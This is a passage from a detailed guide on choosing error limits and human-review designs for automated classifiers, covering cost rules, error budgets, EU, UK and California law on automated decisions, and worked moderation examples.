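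The alternative is a relative standard, under which the classifier must do at least as well as the current process. With reviewers at a 4% error rate, the classifier's limit is also 4%, which is stricter than the cost rule's 9% for $10 decisions but looser than an absolute budget of 3%.

People who want wider use of AI tend to favour the relative standard. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that holding algorithms to a higher standard than people would stigmatise AI and discourage its use (ITIF, 2019). Mainz, Munch and Bjerring go further in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*. Meta also uses a relative standard when it claims that its AI makes 13% fewer errors than people.

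Professionals and patients often want software to do better than people. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff of a Danish radiology department would accept errors in 11.3% of human reports on knee X-rays but 6.8% of an AI's. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said an AI must match the best dermatologist. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a person or an AI decided.

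A much larger survey, reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), found no consistent double standard between algorithms and human experts. The 3,086 respondents in Germany considered predictions such as whether borrowers would default. On average, they thought about a quarter of algorithmic decisions were wrong, and would accept error rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their own estimates. Their answers for human experts were not consistently different.

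The survey also shows why a company shouldn't copy its limits from public opinion. Respondents considered 1,000 borrowers, 21 of whom would default. On average, they wanted the algorithm to catch 20 of the 21 and would let it wrongly flag 58 others. At those averages, about three quarters of the flagged borrowers would not default, which few respondents can have intended. An absolute limit on wrong removals should state the share of flags that may be wrong, because a limit on the false positive rate doesn't show that share.

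A more serious weakness of the relative standard is that a bad process is easy to beat. If overworked reviewers get 30% of decisions wrong, a classifier that gets 29% wrong will pass. The company can also make the test easier by giving its reviewers less time.

Standards can also slip when each new system is compared only with the one before it. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to add no risk compared with the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk may rise unnoticed when baselines shift. If a company accepts any replacement whose error rate is at most one percentage point higher than the previous system's, three replacements can raise the rate from 4% to 7%. Total errors also rise with volume, so if automation lets a newspaper publish ten times as many comments, the same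 error rate produces ten times as many errors.

Setting an acceptable error rate also requires choosing whom to compare the system with. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the choice between the average person and the best one depends on the system's role. An AI that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but one that only helps decide which patients a dermatologist sees first may not need to. Likewise, a classifier that ranks comments for moderators can be less accurate than one that deletes comments.

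A company can use both standards by requiring the classifier's error rate to stay below a fixed ceiling and to be no higher than the reviewers' error rate on a stated date. The ceiling prevents a poor review process from setting the standard. Fixing the date keeps the standard from loosening if the reviewers later get worse.

### Objections to a cost rule

Some harms have no obvious price. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that weighting the two kinds of error assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which many people reject. But a company that refuses to name a price still makes this comparison when it sets a limit. With *r* at $0.50 and *h* at 4%, a limit of 4.5% implies that a mistake costs $100. Working out that figure at least lets others challenge it. Where nobody can defend a price, Lonkar recommends grouping errors by severity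 and reporting how often each kind occurs. The company can then set a limit for each group without using money.

In a related criticism, Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms, such as error rates, are only loosely related to real outcomes. Two sites with the same share of wrong removals can treat people very differently if one restores comments within an hour and the other never replies to appeals. The rule can reflect this only if the company finds out what happened to the people affected and includes it in *L*.

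Irreversible decisions need more than a higher *L*. A newspaper can restore a deleted comment, although the discussion may have ended by then, but a person who missed a legal deadline because a classifier misrouted a letter may have no remedy. The company can often make the automated action reversible. For example, the software can hide a comment until a person confirms the deletion, or pause a claim instead of refusing it. If the action can't be made reversible, the company has good reason to leave the decision to people even when the rule favours automation.

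An average cost per miss can hide rare but very costly errors. Suppose a classifier misses 10,000 messages, of which 9,999 are insults that cost $5 each and one is a threat that leads to an attack costing $100,000. The average cost is $15, which gives a limit of 7.3%. That is too strict for insults, whose own limit is 14%, and far too lenient for threats. Lonkar proves that under any weighted average, a system can fail completely on the critical part and still outscore one that is moderately good at everything. The remedy is to set a separate limit for each critical type of error, which good results elsewhere cannot offset.

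Low error limits take many labels to test. Even if a sample contains no errors, it needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − *η*) labels to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most *η*. A limit of 1% requires 299 labels, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Texts from the same author or thread tend to share errors, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

Software can also make the same mistake many times at once. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* feared AI errors for this reason. A single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage by comparison. A thousand wrong removals that affect one community in an afternoon probably do more harm than a thousand scattered over a year, but the cost rule counts them equally. However, a company that finds a systematic error can reverse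 every instance together, which is rarely possible with scattered human mistakes. Until it finds the error, it can limit the damage by stopping automatic removals when their number jumps or when many of them share a phrase.

The hardest objection for the rule to meet is that the company saves the cost of review, while the people it wrongly removes bear much of the harm. In the earlier example with 2% prevalence, reviewing the flags is worthwhile if a false positive costs more than about $2.16. If the company counts only its own $2 loss, it should stop reviewing, but if it adds the $8 of harm to the commenter, it should clearly continue. The company must therefore count other people's losses in full, though it has an incentive to underestimate them.

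The company can ask the people affected, but they won't all agree. Rebitschek and colleagues found that people who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept algorithms that wrongly rate applicants as suitable. Readers who are often the target of abuse may similarly tolerate more wrong removals than readers whose dialect the classifier misreads. Adding up the harm from errors can't settle this conflict, because a gain for one group doesn't compensate another. A maximum error rate for each group at least prevents the company from concentrating errors on one group.

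### Writing the error budget

The company should write down its error limits before anyone sees the test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose limits that the classifier already meets. Here is part of an error budget that a newspaper might write for its English comments.

| Slice and automatic decision | Limit | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Insults: reject flagged comments | 15% of flags wrong | At most 59 wrong in a sample of 500 |
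| Insults: accept unflagged comments | 1% violating | At most 11 violating in a sample of 2,000 |
| Possible threats: accept unflagged comments | 0.1% violating | None violating in a sample of 2,995 |

The first limit is the 16.7% from the cost rule, rounded down. The rule would allow at least 2.5% (*r*/*M*) for the second, but the newspaper chose a stricter limit to protect the people whom readers insult. The third isn't based on a cost. The budget should record these reasons, the values of *h*, *r*, *F* and *M*, the version of the policy that the labellers apply, and the name of the person who approved each limit. That person shouldn't be the vendor or a manager whose bonus depends on the savings.

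A slice passes only if the whole confidence interval from its sample lies within the limit. In the first row, 59 errors in 500 is 11.8%, but the Wilson interval reaches almost to 15%. Testing several limits raises the probability that at least one slice passes by luck. If all three slices were exactly at their limits, that probability could be as high as 10%. Lonkar's solution is to require a higher confidence level for each test, which takes more labels.

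The budget must also state what happens if a slice fails or has too few labels. Deng's method sets separate limits for approving and blocking transactions, and people continue to decide any group of cases without enough evidence. The newspaper might have only 1,500 labelled comments for possible threats. Its moderators would then continue to decide those cases, even if the classifier made no errors on the labelled comments.

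Exceptions can make a written limit worthless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's rule that its system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the developer also says the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a test identifies. The reviewers argue that the developer's framework should set thresholds for that decision too. A newspaper that wants to allow exceptions should state who may grant one, on what grounds and for how long.

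Finally, the newspaper needs separate samples for choosing a design and for testing it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a reliability target, looks for the cheapest combination of AI and human review that meets it, then tests that combination on new cases. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses. In their trial on audits of medical records, two AI systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with the first system and 29.6% with the second. The procedure can show that a system reaches 76%, but it can't show whether 76% is good enough for medical records.

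If a slice fails, the newspaper can improve the classifier, or revise the limit and state why. In either case, it should draw a new sample, because the old one has already influenced the decision.

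## Where the law requires a person or a published error rate

Even when a classifier meets a company's own error budget, the law limits what the company may do with it. Few laws forbid software to decide alone. More often, the law requires a person when someone complains or when a decision has serious consequences. The EU also requires many online services to publish the error rate of their moderation software.

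| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15(1)(e) | Online intermediaries, except small firms | A yearly report on the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms, except small firms | Qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints | In force |
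| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations of any size that handle personal data | No solely automated decisions with serious effects, with three exceptions | In force, amendment under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Systems that people can effectively oversee | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Organisations under UK data protection law | Human intervention on request after a serious automated decision | In force since February 2026 |
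| California privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Compliance from January 2027 |
| California law of September 2026 | Employers | No firing decisions by AI alone | Enacted |

### Removals and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act lets software remove a post without a person seeing it. Under Article 17 of the text published by the Council of the EU, a company that stores users' posts must tell the author why it removed their post and whether it used automated means. This requirement does not cover deceptive bulk advertising. The company must also tell anyone who reports an illegal post whether software handled the report.

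A person must be involved when the author of a post complains. Online platforms, which store users' posts and spread them to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decisions, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Software can sort complaints or suggest an answer, but on a plain reading, a person must contribute to each decision. People whose reports the platform rejected can also complain, so complaints reveal some misses as well as wrong removals.

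Handling complaints takes much less work than reviewing every removal. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 3,560 comments, 1,960 of them wrongly. If it removes them all and one in ten of the wrong removals leads to a complaint, staff must handle 196 complaints, plus any from people whose comments did break the rules. No one reviews the other 1,764 wrong removals, so those comments stay down.

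*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites European Commission figures showing that, over two years, users contested about 165 million decisions across all platforms, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. As with other appeals data, neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions.

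Two other articles limit automation less directly. Article 12 requires companies to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a case-by-case assessment of the number of violations, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. Article 23 doesn't expressly require a person to make the assessment, but a classifier's score for a single post can't provide those facts.

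A newspaper's comment section may be exempt from the complaint rules. The Act's preamble gives online newspaper comments as an example of a minor feature that need not make its owner an online platform, if they are clearly secondary to the news. The newspaper still stores the comments, so it must give reasons for removing them. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from the complaint rules and the yearly report, unless they run a very large platform, but they must also give reasons for removals.

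### What the yearly report must contain

Article 15(1)(e) covers more companies than the complaint rules do, including any newspaper that stores readers' comments and is not a small firm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies accuracy, precision and recall as the measures, with separate rows for each classifier. The company must also describe how it calculated them and, where possible, how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories. It may add the accuracy of its human reviewers, which would help readers judge whether the software does worse than they do.

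Very large platforms must report twice a year. Article 42(2)(c) requires a breakdown by language, which several of them failed to provide for late 2025. In that breakdown, a German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the speech and as English if it is in the subtitles. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists further reports from August 2026. For other companies, 2026 is the first full calendar year on the common template, and their reports are due by the end of February 2027.

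The template doesn't make clear which decisions the figures must cover. Before the template existed, Wei and colleagues had called for the law to clarify "accuracy". Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that a company can still count every removal that nobody successfully contested as correct. If 1,000 of 10,000 removals are wrong and users get 100 of them reversed, this method gives an accuracy of 99%, while a random sample would show about 90%. Under the template, companies also report recall "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on what the software left up. A company should therefore say in its description that its sample included unflagged posts.

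The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require companies to declare a target in advance. A company that truthfully reports a precision of 60% has met its reporting duty. However, Article 14(4) requires the company to enforce its rules in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner, and such a low figure could count against it under that article.

### Decisions that seriously affect someone

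The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can prohibit an automated decision no matter how accurate the classifier is. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, which insurance claims and readers' comments often contain.

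Rejecting a job application or refusing an insurance claim would normally be serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, while sending a customer's message to the wrong department usually would not be. Rejecting a single comment is probably too minor, but restricting an account may not be. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X's automated restriction of an account's visibility because its owner used it for work.

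A company can't avoid the rule just by having software produce a score and leaving the final decision to someone else. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

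The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores insurance claims for fraud if the insurer's staff nearly always follow the score. The judgment doesn't specify how often staff must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may use automated decisions. Companies could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

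The member states' first draft appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft again described a right not to be subject to automated processing (Agence Europe, *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026), but talks can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 applies.

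### High-risk uses under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to make every decision, so monitoring with the power to intervene may be enough where the GDPR doesn't demand more.

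The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness, prices life or health insurance, or classifies emergency calls. Content moderation isn't on the list. A classifier that only does preparatory work for a listed use may be exempt from the rules unless it profiles people.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment it adopted on 29 June 2026, a date given by the Society for Computers & Law. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, which match the draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The delay helps little if an employer automatically rejects applications, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

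### The UK, California and decisions about work

The UK loosened its rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK version of Article 22 and generally lets software make serious decisions alone. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. A UK insurer may therefore let a classifier refuse a claim for a stolen bicycle and involve a person only if the claimant objects. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical details in a claim.

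A California law of September 2026 targets firing decisions made by AI alone. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations also require businesses to give notice before they use software in place of a person for significant decisions about employment, lending, housing, education or healthcare. Businesses must also let people opt out, though they can usually instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. Neither the law nor the regulations cover the rejection of a reader's comment.

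The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a comparable rule for people who find work through apps, such as delivery couriers. It requires human oversight and human review of automated decisions (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

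### When a person's approval counts

EU data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. Otherwise, companies could easily evade these rules by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

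The UK and California apply similar tests. The UK test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation and consider other factors. If they routinely agree with it and can't show that they really assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. California's privacy regulations require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

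Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that employees had reviewed the software's findings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

A reviewer can agree with a classifier almost every time and still be reviewing its decisions properly. If 98% of a classifier's refusals are right, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them, and one who never read the files would approve 100%. The earlier test with deliberately wrong flags can distinguish the two. The company should also record how long reviewers spend on each case, which documents they open and why they agree or disagree. A reviewer with 15 to 20 seconds per item, like the moderators in India, could hardly consider all the relevant data in an insurance claim.

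The review must also cover each refusal individually. An insurer that rechecks 5% of its automated refusals has still made the other 95% without a person. The same problem arises if staff decide only the uncertain claims and the software refuses the other suspicious ones on its own. The Digital Services Act allows a platform to remove posts in either way, but an insurer in the EU that refuses people's claims needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR or a person who really considers each refusal.

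## Choosing which decisions people take

Once a company has measured its classifier's errors and set its limits, it can choose a supervision design, which determines which decisions people take, check, sample or hear on appeal. The table compares six designs using the earlier example of 100,000 comments, 2% of which are violations. The classifier flags 1,960 harmless comments and misses 400 violations. A review costs $0.50 and an appeal costs $3. Reviewers reverse 80% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones, and one in ten people appeal when the classifier wrongly removes their comment.

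| Design | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case with the classifier's advice | $50,000 | Both kinds, if the reviewer notices them | Errors the reviewer accepts or adds | Reviewers who are more accurate than the classifier and have time to read |
| The classifier accepts alone; people check its flags | $1,780 | 1,568 wrong flags | 392 wrong flags, 400 misses and 80 violations that reviewers release | Few violations among unflagged comments |
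| The classifier removes alone; people check the rest | $48,220 | Misses, if the reviewer notices them | All 1,960 wrong removals | Very high precision |
| People decide the uncertain middle, here 5,000 comments | $2,500 | Errors with middling scores | Errors with very high or low scores | Scores that separate easy cases from hard ones |
| The classifier decides everything; people audit 5% | $2,500 | Up to about 118 errors | The other 2,242 or more | An error rate within the limit |
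| The classifier decides everything; people hear appeals | $588 | At most 196 wrong removals | At least 1,764 wrong removals and nearly all misses | People who notice errors and can contest them |

### What each design leaves uncorrected

Having a person decide every case gives less protection as the workload grows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that busy reviewers end up approving whatever they see. A more accurate classifier can also make reviewers careless. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A company that needs a person on every case can have reviewers decide before they see the classifier's answer. *Beyond AI advice*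 (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from people and AI is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

Letting the classifier decide alone on one group of texts saves the most review work when the errors are concentrated in the other group. In the example, the few flagged comments contain 83% of the errors, so people can catch most errors by checking only those comments. Letting the classifier remove comments alone while people read everything else takes 27 times as much reviewing and misses that 83%. That design suits a corpus where the classifier's removals are nearly always right and a single miss could be dangerous.

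When people decide the cases with middling scores, the software acts alone on very high and very low ones. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes platforms that send possible hate speech to a reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. The rule can use more than one score. In an example from Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, the software blocks an image if its confidence is above 95% that the image shows a nipple and above 80% that there is no baby in it.

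The reviewers' decisions on uncertain cases are also useful as training data. In *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, a study for Ofcom by Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023), platforms said they improve their algorithms by having people label the content that the algorithms classify with low confidence. But reviewers who see only uncertain cases can't catch the errors the classifier makes with high confidence. If a reader insults a group with a code word that the classifier treats as harmless, the comment gets a low score and no reviewer sees it.

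Audits measure errors but correct few of them. In the example, a 5% audit would find about 98 wrong removals and 20 misses and leave the rest uncorrected. Appeals need even less reviewer time, but they depend on the people affected to find the errors. The two work well together because the audit shows how many wrong removals nobody appealed.

Large services usually combine designs. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network Bluesky attached some warning labels to posts within seconds and others only after hours or days. The researchers inferred that the fast labels were automated and the slow ones involved people, although timing is only indirect evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining designs according to the stakes. For example, an insurer could have people decide claims above a certain value or from vulnerable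 customers, and audit the automated decisions on the rest.

### The criteria, in order

A company should consider its legal duties first, then how severe and reversible a mistake would be, the measured error rate, the quality of the classifier's scores, the reviewers' accuracy on hard cases, volume and speed, and finally whether people can contest a mistake. The order matters because an earlier factor can rule out designs that later ones would favour. For example, a low error rate doesn't remove a legal duty to involve a person.

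People must decide all the refusals where the law requires a person to consider each one, as it can for insurance claims in the EU. The classifier may still be able to approve claims alone.

Severity can be a reason for or against automating a decision. Kayyali says that platforms are likely to take down suspected child sexual abuse material immediately, because leaving it up until a reviewer sees it does serious harm. They are also likely to suspend or freeze the account, which is a serious mistake if the classifier is wrong. The company should therefore consider how much harm each action does and whether the action can be undone. A warning screen over a picture, for example, is easy to remove.

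The classifier can then decide the remaining cases alone only if the whole confidence interval for its measured error rate is below the limit. If the limit falls inside the interval, the company needs more labels or needs people to take some of the decisions.

### Whether the scores find the errors

Reviewing only the uncertain cases works if errors are much more common among them than elsewhere. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Performance Predictors* with LLMs that moderated text and video. In their main cost setting, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, and they assumed that reviewers correct every error they see. Under those assumptions, review lowers the total cost only if the LLM misclassified more than about 64% of the cases sent to people.

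One of the LLMs, GPT-4o-mini, made 150 errors in a test of about 900 text judgements. The researchers first used the probabilities the LLM gave its possible answers to select 331 uncertain cases for people to review. Based on the published scores, the LLM was wrong in only about a third of those cases. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the LLM's errors from several signals, including its stated confidence. This model selected 148 cases for review, and the LLM was wrong in about two thirds of them.

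Bachar and colleagues report a total cost of $127 without review, $132 with the simple signal and $38 with the trained model. The $38 figure is too low, because 148 reviews alone would cost about $80 at their prices. Their formula double-counts the saving from each error a reviewer catches, first by leaving out the error's cost and then by subtracting that cost from the total. Counting the saving once gives totals of roughly $127, over $200 and $120, respectively. The trained model then saves little, and the simple signal costs much more than no review. Cheaper reviews would improve both results.

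A classifier's uncertainty also isn't the same as disagreement between people. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments, each labeled with the share of raters, *p*, who had called it toxic. In Yadav's main example, the loss is 5*p* for leaving a comment up, 1 − *p* for removing it, and 0.5 for passing it to a person.

With these costs, human review is worthwhile when between 10% and 50% of raters call a comment toxic. It saves the most when one in six do, because leaving the comment up and removing it both cost 0.83. When half do, removing the comment costs 0.5, the same as review, so review saves nothing. The most disputed comments are therefore not the best ones to send to people if the aim is to reduce costs.

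When Yadav sent comments to people in order of the model's uncertainty, the average cost over all possible amounts of review was 0.504, compared with 0.546 for a random order and 0.417 for an ideal one. The improvement over random order was partly luck, because the model was badly calibrated. Only about 24% of raters called a comment toxic when the model scored it 0.5, which is close to the one in six at which review reduces the cost most. Ordering by uncertainty could fail if the costs were different or someone corrected the scores.

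A publisher may still want people to judge satire and other disputed comments, whatever the cost. The model's uncertainty was slightly worse than chance at identifying such comments, with an AUC of 0.46. Measuring its uncertainty about each of six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, gave an AUC of 0.75.

### Reviewers, volume and appeals

Sending hard cases to people helps only if people are good at them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends automating easy cases and sending experts the hard ones, which depend on cultural context or unclear intent, along with an LLM's written reasons. This makes sense if the experts know something the LLM doesn't. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which, on three difficult tasks, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on examples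 unlike its training data. The company should therefore measure reviewers' errors on the cases it plans to send them, rather than rely on their average error rate.

Some cases are hard because people disagree about the rule. Feerst calls this a subjectivity problem and warns against treating it as an accuracy problem. If 50 people can't agree whether a post breaks a rule, sending it to one of them only adds another opinion. Bachar and colleagues allowed their LLMs to label a case as having insufficient evidence or an unclear policy. They suggest sending cases with insufficient evidence to a senior reviewer and using those with an unclear policy to improve the policy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, still lists who should review a case and how to resolve disagreements among the open questions.

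Reviewers must also have enough time. At 90 seconds each, the 5,000 uncertain comments in the table would take 125 hours to review. The company needs a rule for comments still in the queue at the end of the day, because publishing them and hiding them are both automated decisions. If the staff can't handle the volume, reviewing fewer comments carefully is better than the ceremonial sign-off that *LAAF* (2026) warns about. Platforms can also save work by applying a moderator's decision on a post to its duplicates, as Winder and colleagues describe, although this copies the moderator's mistakes.

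The ability to contest an error comes last because it can't justify a high error rate, but where the people affected can't notice or contest errors, the company must audit for them itself. The author of a deleted comment can see that it has gone, while a customer whose complaint went to the wrong department may know only that nobody has replied. Some readers can see abuse that the classifier missed, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. Relying on reports can work for insults on a public page, but not in a closed group where everyone approves of the abuse.

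### One classifier on three corpora

Suppose a publisher uses the same classifier for comments in English, German and Dutch. A wrong decision costs $10, a review costs $0.50 and reviewers get 4% of decisions wrong, so the earlier cost rule sets the limit on the classifier's error rate at 9%. No law requires a person to make the decisions, and the publisher can restore any comment it removes. Labellers have judged a random sample of the classifier's decisions in each language.

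| Comments | Errors in the sample | Error rate (95% interval) | Expected cost of an automated decision | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 of 1,100 | 3% (2% to 4%) | $0.30 | Classifier alone, with audits |
| German | 32 of 400 | 8% (6% to 11%) | $0.80 | Partial review or more labels |
| Dutch | 140 of 700 | 20% (17% to 23%) | $2.00 | People, or a better classifier |

A reviewed decision costs $0.50 for the review plus 4% of $10 for expected errors, or $0.90. In English, the classifier is cheaper even at the top of its error-rate interval, and it probably makes fewer errors than the reviewers. Reviewing every English decision would cost three times as much and could make the results worse. The publisher still needs audits, because the classifier's 3% error rate describes only the comments from which the publisher drew its sample.

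In German, the measured rate is below 9%, but the true rate could be as high as 11%. If the publisher keeps measuring 8%, it will need about 3,200 labels in all to bring the whole interval under the limit. The extra 2,800 would cost around $3,000 if two people judge each comment and a third settles disagreements. Automation saves only $0.10 per decision compared with full review, so the publisher would recover the cost of the labels after about 30,000 decisions.

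Reviewing only some comments may be better value. Suppose the quarter of German comments with the most uncertain scores contains three quarters of the classifier's errors. Suppose also that reviewers get 10% of those comments wrong and 2% of the rest. For 10,000 comments, the results would be as follows.

| Who decides the German comments | Reviews | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
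| The classifier alone | 0 | 800 | $8,000 |
| People decide the uncertain quarter | 2,500 | 450 | $5,750 |
| People decide everything | 10,000 | 400 | $9,000 |

Partial review removes almost as many errors as full review for less than two thirds of the cost. It would lose its advantage over the classifier alone if reviewers got more than 19% of the uncertain comments wrong, or if the scores did not predict errors. In the second case, a quarter of the comments would contain only a quarter of the errors, and reviewing that quarter would bring the total cost to $8,250, more than with no review. The publisher should test both assumptions on a new sample before relying on them.

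For Dutch comments, even the lower end of the interval is far above 9%. More labels would narrow the interval but are very unlikely to change the choice. People should decide on these comments until the publisher has a classifier that passes. The publisher can use partial review only if it finds a group of Dutch comments on which the classifier's error rate is within the limit and confirms this with a separate sample.

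If a wrong decision costs $50 instead of $10 and nothing else changes, the limit falls to 5%. That is below the whole German interval, so the classifier can no longer decide all the German comments alone. Partial review still costs slightly less than full review, at $2.38 per comment against $2.50. The choices for English and Dutch stay the same. If a wrong decision still costs $10 but a review costs $1, the limit rises to 14%, and the classifier can decide all the German comments alone, but still not the Dutch ones.

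### What the READY framework adds

READY, Scale AI's framework for finding the cheapest reliable mix of AI and human review, combines several of these criteria in one test. Chatrath and colleagues tried it on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave an answer and a confidence, and the case would go to a clinician if the confidence was below a threshold. The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it.

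With *c* for the share of cases the AI decides alone, *a* for its accuracy on them and *b* for the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, the reliability of the whole process is:

reliability = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

To pass, a system needed a reliability of at least 76% at the lower end of its confidence range. The table shows five of the 16 systems. The last column gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each would still pass.

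| System | Accuracy alone | Cases for review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails at any accuracy |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

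Without human review, GLM-5.2 was as accurate as any other system. It also needed the least review, but it failed because its lower bound was below the target. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it pass at that threshold, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only by sending every case to people. It used only five different confidence values, and none of them gave a usable threshold. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A company that compares classifiers by accuracy alone could therefore choose one that needs far more review.

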